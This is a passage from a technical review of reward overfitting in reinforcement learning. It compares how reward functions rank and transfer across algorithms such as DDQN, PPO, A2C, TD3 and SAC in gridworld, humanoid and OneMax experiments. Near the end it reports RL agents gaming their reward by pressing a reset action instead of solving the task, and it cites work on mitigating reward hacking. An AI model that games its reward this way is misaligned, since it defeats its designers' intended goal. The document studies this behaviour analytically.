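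The paper's appendix lists the nine best reward functions for each deep algorithm. PPO and A2C have seven of the nine in common. DDQN shares four with PPO and three with A2C. Two random selections of nine from 107 would share fewer than one on average, and three or more only about 3% of the time. Three functions are on all three lists: [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], [0, 0, 5.5, 10] and [−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 1].

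Some of the best reward functions for DDQN are therefore also among the best for PPO and A2C, even though DDQN's overall ranking is uncorrelated with theirs. This is possible because τ gives every pair of functions equal weight. Three functions near the top of both rankings guarantee agreement on only about 276 of the 5,671 pairs among 107 functions, which adds roughly 0.05 to τ.

A designer cares much more about the top of the ranking than about the order of the 60th and 80th reward functions. A function picked at random from PPO's nine best has a 44% chance of being among DDQN's nine best, compared with 8% for one picked from all 107. By this measure, testing with one deep algorithm is quite informative about another.

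But the other five functions in DDQN's top nine are among those with the largest gaps between DDQN and PPO, and also between DDQN and A2C:

- [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]
- [−0.4, −0.5, 0, 1]
- [−1, −0.6, −0.8, 1]
- [−1, −0.7, −0.5, 1]
- [−0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 1]

The gaps almost certainly favour DDQN, since none of these functions made the top nine for A2C or PPO. The second, third and fourth functions penalize the agent on every hungry step, which encourages exploration in DDQN but not in A2C or PPO.

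### Rescaled versions of the task metric

Several of the 107 functions are the task metric multiplied by one number and shifted by another. For example, [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is the metric times 10.5, minus 0.5. These functions are useful for comparing learners because they have the same optimal policy as the metric, wherever the food and water are.

With this function, Q-learning scored about 300,000, or 60 sated steps per episode, and A2C scored about 60,000, or 12 sated steps. Since the optimal policy is the same, the difference must come from learning. The factor of 10.5 does not affect a Q-table that starts at zero, and the subtraction gives it a head start of about five sated steps. In A2C, the same factor cuts the relative influence of the entropy bonus to about a tenth.

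The reward function [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is a weaker example of overfitting than the fivefold gap suggests, because it is one of A2C's nine best. At least 98 of the 107 functions therefore scored no more than about 60,000 with A2C. The function wouldn't meet the illustrative test that Booth and colleagues give for their first hypothesis, which is ranking in the top quarter with one algorithm and the bottom quarter with another. The gap mainly reflects that A2C, at these settings, did badly with nearly every reward function. This also casts some doubt on Booth and colleagues' assumption that all the algorithms they compare are generally capable of learning.

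Better evidence comes from comparing the metric with [−1, −1, 10, 10], which is the metric times 11, minus 1. The plain metric beat every other function with PPO and A2C, but with DDQN it missed the top nine, which included [−1, −1, 10, 10]. The two functions have identical optimal policies, so either the learners respond differently to scale and offset or ten trials were too few to rank them correctly. If the averages are right, one of the two is overfit by the definition used here, unless their overall averages are equal.

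Q-learning and DDQN also seem to differ more when rewards are large. Of the nine reward functions with the biggest gaps between them, seven include rewards or penalties of 8 or more, and one goes up to 100. None of these seven is in DDQN's top nine, so Q-learning probably did well with them and DDQN did badly. None of the nine functions with the biggest gaps between PPO and DDQN has a value above 1. We would expect this pattern if reward size affects a network but not a table, but the evidence is only suggestive without the scores for all 107 functions.

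Two algorithms can have the same best reward function but perform differently with it. The plain metric was the best choice for both PPO and A2C, yet the gap between their results with it was among the nine largest.

A designer couldn't detect any of this by inspecting the reward function alone. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that requires no training. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same trajectories by return, and Kendall's $\tau_b$ measures the agreement. The paper proves that, in tasks that never end, a positive linear change to expected returns preserves the order of all trajectory distributions. The same is true in Hungry Thirsty because its episodes have a fixed length. A student poster, *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Khandoker, Muslimani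 and Taylor), reports applying a check of this kind to [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] on a 4 × 4 grid and getting a value of roughly 1 for both good and bad trajectories.

Muslimani and colleagues list reward overfitting among the drawbacks of judging a reward function by training agents, and their check avoids it. In a study of 11 practitioners choosing between reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, access to the check led to a 41% increase in how often they chose functions that trained good policies. But if the person ranks trajectories by the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1] and [−1, −1, 10, 10] get the same perfect score, so the designer can't use the check to choose between them for DDQN.

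### A retest of DDQN's best function

Booth and colleagues reran one comparison between algorithms, in which the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] had averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over the first ten trials. The score is the number of sated steps in a million. Random actions would produce at most a few hundred, so the A2C agents had learned nothing useful about eating. They may have learned to drink, since the function gives a reward of 0.2 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty.

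They then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm:

| | First 10 trials | Interval from 30 more trials | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 232,055 | 94,790 to 182,944 | 138,867 |
| A2C | 107 | −29,040 to 59,114 | 15,037 |
| Gap | 231,948 | | 123,830 |

The gap shrank by almost half but remained statistically significant (p < 0.01). This is good evidence that the function works much better with DDQN than with A2C at these settings.

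DDQN's score with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] probably fell on retesting because the function had ranked first out of 107 on only ten trials, partly by luck. Another function from the user study, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], isn't in DDQN's top nine, yet it averaged 138,092 with DDQN, about the same as the winner did when retested. So it is doubtful that [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] is DDQN's best function.

Some of the luck may have come from the placement of food and water. When they are 16 steps apart, an agent that stays at the water earns about 0.17 per step under this function, while one that keeps trying to reach the food earns about 0.13. These rough estimates leave out discounting, which favours staying even more. The optimal policy in that placement is to stay at the water and go hungry, so a DDQN agent that learned perfectly would score close to zero. An average over ten agents depends a good deal on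 how many of them had such a placement.

Hard placements can't explain A2C's score of 107, since ten random placements are very unlikely to have all been hard. The score's rise to about 15,000 suggests that a few agents succeeded and most failed completely. If a successful agent scores about 232,000 and the rest score zero, an average of 15,000 corresponds to two successes in 30. At that rate, ten trials would include no successes about half the time.

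### The score range behind the intervals

The intervals in the retest also have a technical problem. A Hoeffding interval extends above and below the observed average by

$$R \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials, $R$ is the width of the range in which every score must lie, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error on each side. Booth and colleagues don't state the range. With $\delta = 0.1$, the widths of their intervals for both 1,000 and 30 trials imply a range of 225,000. (The common two-sided formula would imply a smaller one, about 197,000.)

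A range of 225,000 is too small for the comparison of algorithms. If ten Q-learning agents average 300,000, at least one must have scored 300,000 or more. DDQN's first average of 232,055 is also above the limit. The range allows 112 sated steps per episode over 2,000 episodes, which looks ample for the experiments on Q-learning's hyperparameters, but only 45 over 5,000. The same range may have been used for both sets of experiments.

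A wider range gives wider intervals, and the DDQN and A2C intervals begin to overlap when the range passes about 316,000. With a range of 350,000, where the vertical axes of the published plots end, DDQN's interval would run from about 70,000 to 207,000 and A2C's from below zero to 84,000. If the paper used the formula above, each end of an interval holds with 90% probability, but the formula guarantees only 80% probability that both ends hold.

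The conclusion still holds because it depends on the significance test rather than the intervals. That test, a Mann–Whitney U-test, uses only the order of the individual scores, so no assumption about their range can affect it.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

As with the tabular sweep, Booth and colleagues don't report how well any algorithm's ranking of the rewards agrees with its own ranking when the experiment is repeated, so there is no baseline for judging the correlations between algorithms.

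Chance could move a reward function a long way up or down the A2C ranking, depending on whether one of its ten agents happened to find the food. If two in 30 agents succeed and score 232,000 each, the average of ten trials has a standard deviation of about 18,000, and at least 98 functions scored between zero and roughly 60,000.

A standard approximation shows what this does to a correlation:

$$\text{measured} \approx \text{true} \times \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

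Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are each ranking's correlation with a repeat of itself. The formula is exact for ordinary linear correlation under simple assumptions about the noise, but only a rough guide for τ. If $\rho$ is 0.3 for A2C and 0.6 for DDQN, a perfect true correlation between their rankings would appear as about 0.42, which would have been easy to detect in this experiment. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which would have been hard to distinguish from zero.

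Noise alone is therefore unlikely to have hidden close agreement between the algorithms, unless some of the rankings are almost entirely random. The correlation of 0.25 between PPO and A2C suggests that their two rankings are not. But noise could easily have hidden moderate agreement. Repeating the DDQN trials once with new seeds would provide the missing baseline for that algorithm, and would take about 55 hours at the reported training speed.

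### One setting for each algorithm

Each algorithm ran with only one learning rate, and A2C and PPO each had only one entropy coefficient, so the experiment compares four specific configurations. With a larger entropy coefficient, A2C might have performed better with rewards of 10, and the ranking of the 107 functions under A2C might have been quite different.

This can also complicate the interpretation of results from other tasks. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) switched four deep agents to a very different reward function without retuning them. DQN reached an average reward of 0.2. Duelling DDQN, a more elaborate variant of DQN, learned just as fast at first but then collapsed to −0.5, while PPO and A2C learned slowly and also reached −0.5. The paper suggests that badly tuned hyperparameters caused the collapse, particularly the learning rate decay,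 but did not test this by retuning the agent. With three seeds per agent, chance may also have contributed to the result.

Tuning doesn't always fix an algorithm's poor performance. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) tested agents in a model of the climate and the economy. DQN and duelling double DQN performed fairly consistently across reward functions, but A2C did poorly with the same number of episodes, even after substantial tuning. The study's tentative explanation is that the DQN agents benefited from replaying old experience and that the way A2C samples actions hurt its performance. A2C's poor scores in Hungry Thirsty might have a similar cause.

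It is also unclear which deep algorithm is most sensitive to the choice of reward. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) trained agents to choose the next type of move in a search for good delivery routes. PPO's results differed less between two reward functions than DDQN's did. On one routing problem, DDQN matched most other methods with a reward for rapid improvement but did worst with a logarithmic reward. Simpler bandit methods, which learn which option earns the most reward, always did at least as well with the logarithmic reward as with the other one.

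The explanation offered there is that DDQN picks actions directly from values learned from the rewards, whereas PPO uses its value estimates only to guide the training of a separate policy. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning the DQN agents in the climate model should also have had trouble, and they were the consistent ones. Two or three reward functions per task are too few to settle the matter.

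### Differences between the tabular and deep tests

It is tempting to compare the correlations in this experiment with those for Q-learning's discount factor and learning rate, and to conclude that deep algorithms are about as prone to reward overfitting as tabular ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways for that:

| | Q-learning's hyperparameters | The four algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Discount factor or learning rate | The algorithm |
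| Reward functions | 5,196 combinations of nine values | 107 written by hand |
| Largest reward | 1 | 100 |
| Training episodes | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Retests | 1,000 agents for each function and context | 30 agents with each of two algorithms, for one function |
| Range of $\tau_b$ | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The first experiment shows that a reward function can be overfit to one hyperparameter setting of tabular Q-learning. The second gives evidence that reward functions can also be overfit to one algorithm, including to one deep algorithm over another. Neither tests whether a reward function can be overfit to one hyperparameter setting of a deep algorithm, because Booth and colleagues never varied the discount factor or learning rate of DDQN, A2C or PPO.

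This leaves a gap in the comparison between tabular Q-learning and deep networks. Reward functions that fail with Q-learning at a low discount factor because the optimal policy changes should also fail with DDQN. But those that fail at a high discount factor because optimistic value estimates persist might do better with DDQN, where these estimates fade in many states at once. Training DDQN with the same 107 functions at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 would test this, and would take less than five days on the machine that Booth and colleagues used.

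## Moving a reward function to another learner in larger tasks

Designers put far more work into a reward function for a task such as humanoid walking than into one for a small gridworld, so they lose more if it stops working when they switch algorithms. The tests in larger tasks cover reward functions written by people, those learned from data, and those selected by automated search.

To find out whether a reward function suits one learner better than another, an experiment needs at least two reward functions and two learners. Let $M(r, L)$ be the average task metric when learner $L$ trains with reward function $r$. The experiment should measure the interaction:

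$$I = \left[ M(r_1, L_1) - M(r_2, L_1) \right] - \left[ M(r_1, L_2) - M(r_2, L_2) \right]$$

If $I$ is zero, replacing $r_2$ with $r_1$ changes the metric by the same amount for both learners. If the two bracketed terms have opposite signs, the better reward function depends on the learner. Many published comparisons report results for only two or three of the four combinations of learner and reward function.

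### A humanoid reward under PPO and FastTD3

TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, such as the target angles of a robot's joints. Its actor outputs a single action instead of a probability for each one. Two critics estimate the value of that action, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Like DDQN, TD3 is off-policy because it learns from a replay memory, whereas PPO is on-policy.

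Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, sped up TD3 by simulating many robots in parallel, training on batches of 32,768 steps, and having the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. FastTD3 learned humanoid walking faster than PPO in two popular simulators, especially on rough ground. But when they trained the Unitree G1 humanoid with both algorithms on the same reward function, the gaits looked very different. They suspected that the existing reward functions had been tuned for PPO, so they tuned one for FastTD3 and tried both reward functions with both algorithms.

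| | PPO | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tuned for PPO | Natural walk | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot |
| Reward tuned for FastTD3 | Trains slowly and walks too slowly to deploy | Smoother, stable walk |

This covers all four combinations of reward function and learner, and the better reward function depends on the learner. But the results are only descriptions of how the robots' movement looked. Seo and colleagues give no scores for smoothness or walking speed and don't say how many runs of each combination they watched. They describe the change to the reward only as "stronger penalty terms", without naming the terms or giving their sizes, so nobody could repeat the swap from the paper alone.

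If each pairing of reward function and algorithm is scored only as a pass or a fail, each reward function works with one of the two algorithms. Whether a reward function counts as overfit then depends entirely on how much weight each algorithm gets. Regardless of the weights, a designer who switches algorithms has to retune the reward.

The failure in the top right cell also differs from most of those in Hungry Thirsty, where agents often learned nothing useful, because FastTD3 did learn to walk. The PPO-tuned reward probably penalized flailing arms too little, but this didn't matter while PPO kept the arms still for other reasons. A designer who had only used PPO would have had no reason to add a larger penalty. Plotting the return wouldn't have revealed the problem either, and Seo and colleagues conclude that episode return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice.

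The published learning curves don't show the effect of retuning, because every experiment except the swap and the transfer to a real robot used the PPO-tuned reward.

### Faults in the learner that look like faults in the reward

*QTOP* (2026), a study of humanoid motion tracking, reports that PPO is still the usual choice for training in massively parallel simulators because it is stable, scales well and has highly optimised implementations. This gives some support to Seo and colleagues' suspicion about where the reward functions came from. People who now want to use an off-policy algorithm inherit reward functions that someone probably tested with PPO.

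Much of the recent work on such algorithms concerns soft actor-critic (SAC). Like TD3, SAC learns from a replay memory, but it samples its actions from a probability distribution and maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) says SAC is appealing for legged robots because the same algorithm could train a robot in simulation and then adapt it on hardware, where PPO's need for thousands of parallel robots is a serious obstacle. It also reports that SAC had consistently performed worse than PPO in massively parallel simulation, and that no earlier work had closed the gap across a broad range of robots and tasks without modifying the reward functions.

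*Bridging the Gap* attributes SAC's trouble to three things:

- The range of actions doesn't match the robot, so the initial exploration is badly calibrated.
- The critic's targets are biased because the algorithm mishandles episodes that end at a time limit.
- Information about reward spreads too slowly on rough terrain.

None of these is a mistake in the reward function, but a designer could easily take them for one. If the permitted range of arm movement is too wide and the robot flails, either a stronger penalty on arm movement or a narrower range might hide the problem. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which trains humanoids with FastTD3 and a similarly accelerated SAC, lists choosing the action range as one of the difficulties and sets it from the robot's joint limits. Seo and colleagues didn't try changing the action range with the PPO-tuned reward,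 so it is unclear how much of the bad gait in their experiment came from the reward.

The time-limit error depends more directly on the reward. As with a Q-table, treating the time limit as the end of the task leaves future reward out of some updates. If a robot earns 1 on every step that it stays upright, episodes stop after 1,000 steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a critic that doesn't receive the time as input learns a value of about 91 instead of 100. The error is proportional to the constant part of the reward, so a bonus of 10 per step would make it ten times as large. It would be much smaller with a reward function whose values average near zero. A designer who compared the two functions using the faulty algorithm might prefer the one that averages near zero because of an advantage that fixing the code would remove.

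Repairing the learner while leaving the reward unchanged can show which of the two is at fault. If the repaired learner then trains well on the original reward, the fault was in the learner.

### PPO, SAC and TD3 with the same reward

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, compared PPO, SAC and TD3 on training a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid to imitate 13 recorded human movements, including walking, squatting and hopping. All three used the DeepMimic reward, which scores the robot at each step on how closely it matches the recording. The researchers trained 65 agents with each algorithm, five for each movement.

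PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 of a possible 1,000 steps with all three, so falling over doesn't explain the gap. PPO earned about 1.7 per step, SAC 1.4 and TD3 1.2, so the PPO robots followed the recordings more closely, as measured by the reward.

PPO may simply be the better algorithm for this task, or the DeepMimic reward may suit it better. Results from one reward function can't distinguish between these explanations, because every bracket in the interaction formula compares two reward functions. The three algorithms also shared a hyperparameter file, so the settings may have been poorly chosen for SAC and TD3. Al-Hafez and colleagues give the result as one reason for making PPO with DeepMimic the library's default. That default is sensible for users, but because of it, people will probably test future changes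 to the reward with PPO first.

A third cell comes from another experiment, in which Al-Hafez and colleagues also used PPO to train the robot with the reward from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to tell the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the robot earns reward when that network classifies its movements as recorded. On 12 of the 13 movements, the median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times as high as with DeepMimic. These errors are distances from the recording, so this measure of success doesn't depend on which reward the agent received.

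Training SAC with the GAIL reward and measuring the same errors for all four combinations of algorithm and reward would complete the comparison. If SAC did better with GAIL than with DeepMimic, the ranking of the two rewards would depend on the algorithm. If SAC lost about as much accuracy as PPO did when GAIL replaced DeepMimic, the gap between the algorithms would depend little on which of these rewards was used.

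### DDQN and PPO controlling a genetic algorithm

More complete measurements come from OneMax, a task outside robotics in which a genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of $n$ zeros and ones. The only feedback on a guess is how many of its positions are correct. On each iteration, the algorithm generates a population of modified guesses, tests them, and keeps the best. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the population size, $\lambda$, based on how good the current guess is. Larger populations require more tests per iteration but make an improvement more likely. The task metric is the total number of tests needed to find the string, so lower is better.

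Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained DDQN on this task and found that an obvious reward function worked badly on longer strings. A longer paper by the same group, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), added PPO. The obvious reward on each iteration is

$$r_t = \Delta f_t - E_t$$

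where $\Delta f_t$ is the number of extra correct positions and $E_t$ is the number of tests, roughly $2\lambda$. They also tried dividing this reward by $n$. Each combination had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. The table gives the average number of tests needed by the best policy from those runs, divided by $n$, with $\gamma$ at 0.99.

| | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
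| DDQN, plain reward | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, reward divided by n | 5.11 | 5.84 | 6.82 | 6.17 |
| PPO, plain reward | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
| PPO, reward divided by n | 5.53 | 6.40 | 7.41 | 8.04 |
| Policy from mathematical theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |
| Near-optimal policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

Dividing by $n$ helped both algorithms at nearly every size and hurt neither, so the same reward function was better for both. The benefit looks much larger for DDQN at $n = 300$, but these scores come from the best policy saved at any point in training, and DDQN often found a good policy and then lost it. Of the policies saved over the whole of training at $n = 100$ with the divided reward, 29% performed close to the theoretical policy, compared with only 9% of those saved in the last quarter. At $n = 300$ the share rounded to zero, so the score of 6.17 came from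 a rare good policy.

With the plain reward, PPO settled early on a poor policy, while with the divided reward, its policy kept changing and never settled. This is puzzling because Nguyen and colleagues normalised the advantages and used no entropy bonus, so the reward scale should have cancelled out of the policy updates. The scale could still have affected the policy through the critic, whose errors become much smaller when the rewards do. If the policy and critic gradients shared a limit on their combined size, as in the version of PPO that Bates and colleagues first used, smaller critic errors would have allowed larger policy updates.

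### A shifted reward that depends on the discount factor

For DDQN, subtracting a constant from every reward helped more than dividing by $n$. At $n = 100$, subtracting 3 lowered the best policy's score from 6.44 to 5.42, while adding 3 raised it to 6.81. This fits the account of optimism given for Q-learning. Raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% didn't solve the problem, so the agent seems to have needed a bias towards untried actions rather than more randomness.

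The best constant varied with $n$, so Nguyen and colleagues wrote a formula that calculates it from the rewards in the first 10,000 random steps. They found the formula's multiplier, 0.0052, with a few trials. They never tried the shifted reward with PPO, so the experiment can't show whether that reward is overfit to DDQN. They did train DDQN with it at five discount factors, whereas Booth and colleagues varied $\gamma$ only for tabular Q-learning.

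The next table shows how far the average policy over all of training fell short of the theoretical policy at $n = 100$. Each value is the area between the two learning curves divided by $n$, and lower is again better.

| Discount factor | Plain reward | Divided by n | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.32 | 3.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.995 | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.9998 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 4.22 |
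| 1 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 4.26 |
| Average | 2.54 | 2.43 | 3.25 |

The shifted reward is by far the best at $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in which Nguyen and colleagues developed it, and by far the worst at 0.995 and above. Its average is also the worst of the three, so by Booth and colleagues' definition it is overfit to a discount factor of 0.99. At all four string lengths, the shifted reward does better than the plain one at $\gamma = 0.99$ and worse at $\gamma = 1$. At $n = 100$, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.41 for these two rewards, far less than the gaps between their scores, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

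This is the clearest measurement of reward overfitting in a deep algorithm outside the gridworld, although it concerns a change of hyperparameter rather than a change of algorithm. Which reward is overfit also depends on which contexts are included. With only 0.99 and 1, the shifted reward would average 2.30 and the plain one 2.65, and the plain reward would be the overfit one.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a high discount factor makes the shift too large for the network. In a task that never ends, subtracting 3 from each reward lowers all values by $3/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. To check this explanation, they measured the size of the gradients, which rose steeply and then levelled off instead of exploding. But gradient size can't explain why training failed at discount factors of 0.995 and above, because the gradients followed the same pattern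 at 0.99, where training worked.

A change of objective may contribute. With the plain reward and no discounting, the rewards of a successful run add up to

$$\sum_t r_t = n - f(x_0) - T$$

where $f(x_0)$ is the number of correct positions at the start and $T$ is the total number of tests. Maximising this is the same as minimising the number of tests, which is the task. If every reward is 3 lower, a run of $K$ iterations loses another $3K$. At $n = 100$, the theoretical policy takes about 150 iterations and 593 tests, so the shift adds 450 to a true cost of 593. The agent then has a strong incentive to use large populations and finish in fewer iterations, even when this takes more tests.

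At $\gamma = 0.99$, the plain reward has the opposite fault. The drawback of a large population is immediate, but a short-sighted agent discounts much of the benefit, and Nguyen and colleagues found that their agents got stuck choosing a population size of 1. The shift favors large populations, which may partly cancel this effect. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the best policy trained with the shifted reward at $\gamma = 1$ scored 5.63, better than the theoretical policy. The agent sometimes found good policies under those conditions but spent most of its training on bad ones.

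With the plain reward, PPO didn't improve at any of the discount factors. With the divided reward, raising $\gamma$ to 1 improved its best policy from 6.40 to 5.97 at $n = 100$, but made it slightly worse at $n = 300$. A week-long automated search over seven hyperparameters, using the divided reward, found settings that made training steadier, but the best policy at $n = 100$ was slightly worse than with the default settings, at 6.62. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that PPO has trouble escaping poor policies in this task. The search doesn't rule out better settings, since it missed the improvement from $\gamma = 1$, which was at the edge of its range. It may have missed this because it scored settings by the whole learning curve as well as the best policy.

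Which reward works better also depends on the length of the string. With DDQN at $\gamma = 1$, the plain reward led to a better policy than the divided one at $n = 500$ (6.24 against 6.66), but a worse one at $n = 2{,}000$ (7.19 against 6.68). At any given length the two functions differ only by a constant factor, so the difference in policies comes from learning. Some of it may be due to chance, because each score belongs to the best policy from a group of runs.

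### Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together

If the best reward function depends on the discount factor, tuning them one after the other can lead to the wrong combination. Suppose a designer uses DDQN at $n = 100$, starts with the plain reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, and wants the lowest figure in the table above.

If the designer tunes the reward first, the shifted reward scores best, at 0.34. No other discount factor improves on that, so the search ends. If the designer tunes the discount factor first, 0.9998 is best, with a score of 0.92. At that setting, the shifted reward scores 4.22 and the divided one 1.04, both worse than 0.92, so the designer keeps the plain reward. The second search ends with a score nearly three times as high as the first, even though the designer chose the best available option at each step.

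Whether it is better to tune the reward or the discount factor first depends on the measure. When the measure is the score of the best policy saved during training, tuning the reward first again leads to the shifted reward with $\gamma = 0.99$, which scores 5.44. Tuning the discount factor first leads to $\gamma = 1$ (5.50) and then to the divided reward (5.40). Adjusting $\gamma$ to 0.9998 then slightly improves the score to 5.397.

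Dierkes and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 by tuning the reward and the hyperparameters jointly. In the example, a joint search would try all 15 combinations, so it couldn't get stuck in this way. With more hyperparameters, there are soon too many combinations to try them all, and an automated method has to choose which ones to train.

Joint tuning finds a reward function and settings that work well together, but the reward may work only at those settings, as the shifted reward does here. Someone publishing a reward function for others to use would need to score each candidate by its average over many settings instead. On the numbers above, the choice would be the reward divided by $n$, which has the lowest average even though it never beats the others by much at any one setting.

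### Steep and flat rewards for running

Small changes to the update rule can also alter how an algorithm responds to the shape of a reward function. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GeMPO*, studied diffusion policies, in which a network turns random noise into an action over several steps. For each state, their method samples several actions, estimates their values, and trains the network to reproduce each action in proportion to a weight. They compared several ways of calculating the weight, including

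$$w_{linear} = \max\left( \frac{Q - \nu}{\lambda}, 0 \right), \qquad w_{square} = w_{linear}^2$$

Here $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $\nu$ is a threshold that depends on the state, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the population size above) controls how strongly the policy changes. A third version uses an exponential.

In one experiment, a simulated cheetah and a simulated two-legged walker were trained to run as fast as possible. The reward was one of four functions, from flattest to steepest: the square root of the speed, the speed itself, its square, or an exponential. Square weighting did better with the two flatter functions, and linear weighting did better with steep ones such as the exponential. Similarly, in a one-step problem with two peaks in the reward, linear weighting did best when the peaks were sharp, and square weighting did best when they were broad.

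Suppose that two sampled actions in a one-step task produce speeds of 1 and 2, and that $\nu$ is zero. If the reward is the speed, linear weighting favours the faster action by 2 to 1, and square weighting favours it by 4 to 1. If the reward is the speed squared, the ratios are 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. Squaring the reward therefore has the same effect as switching from linear to square weighting. If learning works best at some intermediate degree of greediness, then the more steeply the reward rises with speed, the less greedy the learner needs to be.

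The four functions don't always describe the same task over more than one step. Running at a speed of 2 for two steps covers the same distance as standing still for one step and then running at 4. The square-root reward gives the steady run a higher total (2.83 against 2), while the squared reward gives the burst a higher total (16 against 8). The scores in the experiment are mean returns over five runs. If each return was calculated with the agent's own reward function, the scores can show which weighting is better for a given reward, but not which reward makes the robot run furthest.

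Ma and colleagues describe their advice on matching the weighting to the reward as qualitative intuition, not a rule. On six standard locomotion tasks with the usual rewards, the choice of weighting made little difference on average. The linear version scored 113% of SAC's average, and the square and exponential versions each scored 117%.

### Learned rewards and agents that start from scratch

A program can also learn the reward function. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) revisited Singh and colleagues' question of which reward function is best for a learning agent, but used gradients to improve the function instead of testing candidates one at a time. It evaluated a reward function by its effect on agents over their whole lifetimes, each of many episodes. Because the learned function could change its rewards over a lifetime, it could encourage an agent to explore at first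 and later to exploit what it had found.

These learned rewards also worked for agents with different actions and learning algorithms, whereas methods that transferred a policy failed after such changes. The proposed explanation is that a reward captures what an agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. For instance, if someone swaps an agent's left and right controls, a policy of choosing "left" in the corridor leads the wrong way, but a reward for reaching the room at the end of the corridor remains correct.

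This is encouraging for reusing reward functions, but the paper describes its experiments as proofs of concept. Successful transfer also doesn't rule out overfitting. A reward learned with one algorithm might train another algorithm well and still do worse than a reward learned with both. The comparison with policy transfer can't detect this because it compares two ways of transferring knowledge, not two reward functions.

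A reward function learned from human preferences can be harder to reuse with another learner. In a common version of this method, people compare pairs of the agent's trajectories, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on that model's output. These steps repeat as the agent improves. Researchers usually judge the reward model by how well the agent trained alongside it performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead used the finished reward function to train new agents from scratch. In both tabular and continuous control tasks, they found some reward functions that couldn't train a new agent to do what people wanted. The severity of these "relearning failures" depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories it had learned from.

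A likely reason is that the original agent produced most of the examples. If it learned to walk upright early on and never tried crawling, the people giving feedback had no chance to compare the two, and the model's score for crawling would be little more than a guess. A new agent that happened to crawl first might get a high reward for it and never learn to walk.

Relearning can fail even when only the random seed changes. The reward function is then fitted to one training run, not more broadly to PPO or a particular discount factor. Designers who plan to use a learned reward with a new algorithm should therefore first retrain the old one with a new seed. If that also fails, a poor result with the new algorithm is not evidence of a difference between the two.

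*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied this test to a method that uses feedback to correct an imperfect reward function. New agents with different seeds reached near-optimal performance in three simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing blood glucose and responding to a pandemic, so relearning failures aren't inevitable. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when the new agents trained for many more steps than the method had used while repairing the reward. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as the repair used.

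The length of training is therefore also part of the learning context. A designer can follow the advice when retraining the same algorithm, but it is harder to follow when switching algorithms, such as from PPO to SAC, because one step of each doesn't produce the same amount of learning. If the new algorithm learns more from each step, the repaired reward might break down long before training reaches the allotted number of steps.

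### Rewards found by search or written by a language model

Automated searches generate many reward functions, train an agent with each one, and keep the function that produces the best results. The choice depends partly on the learner used in training. The same is true when a human designer tests ideas with one algorithm, but an automated search can test far more of them.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for reward functions based on needs such as hunger. Each need has a weight, a rate at which it grows, and an amount by which the agent can relieve it. The drive, $D$, is the weighted sum of the squared needs, and the agent's reward on each step is the reduction in $D$. The search covered 12 parameters. One version used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on candidates near the best found so far, and the other sampled candidates at random with the same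 budget.

These experiments used PPO as the learner. On the two tasks used for the search, the planned comparisons found no difference between the reward functions selected by CMA-ES and random sampling. The study also tried both functions on a task that the search hadn't used, which tests transfer to another environment but not to another learner. Two functions that perform similarly with PPO could still have very different effects on DDQN or SAC.

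An earlier experiment by the same group shows that a reward of this kind can have the right optimal policy and still mislead an agent. They gave PPO agents a hand-designed version of the reward and a cheap action that reset the agent's needs. The agents learned to press the reset button and stopped solving the task, although solving it was optimal under that reward. The definition of the reward helps to explain how both can be true. The discounted sum of the reductions in drive is

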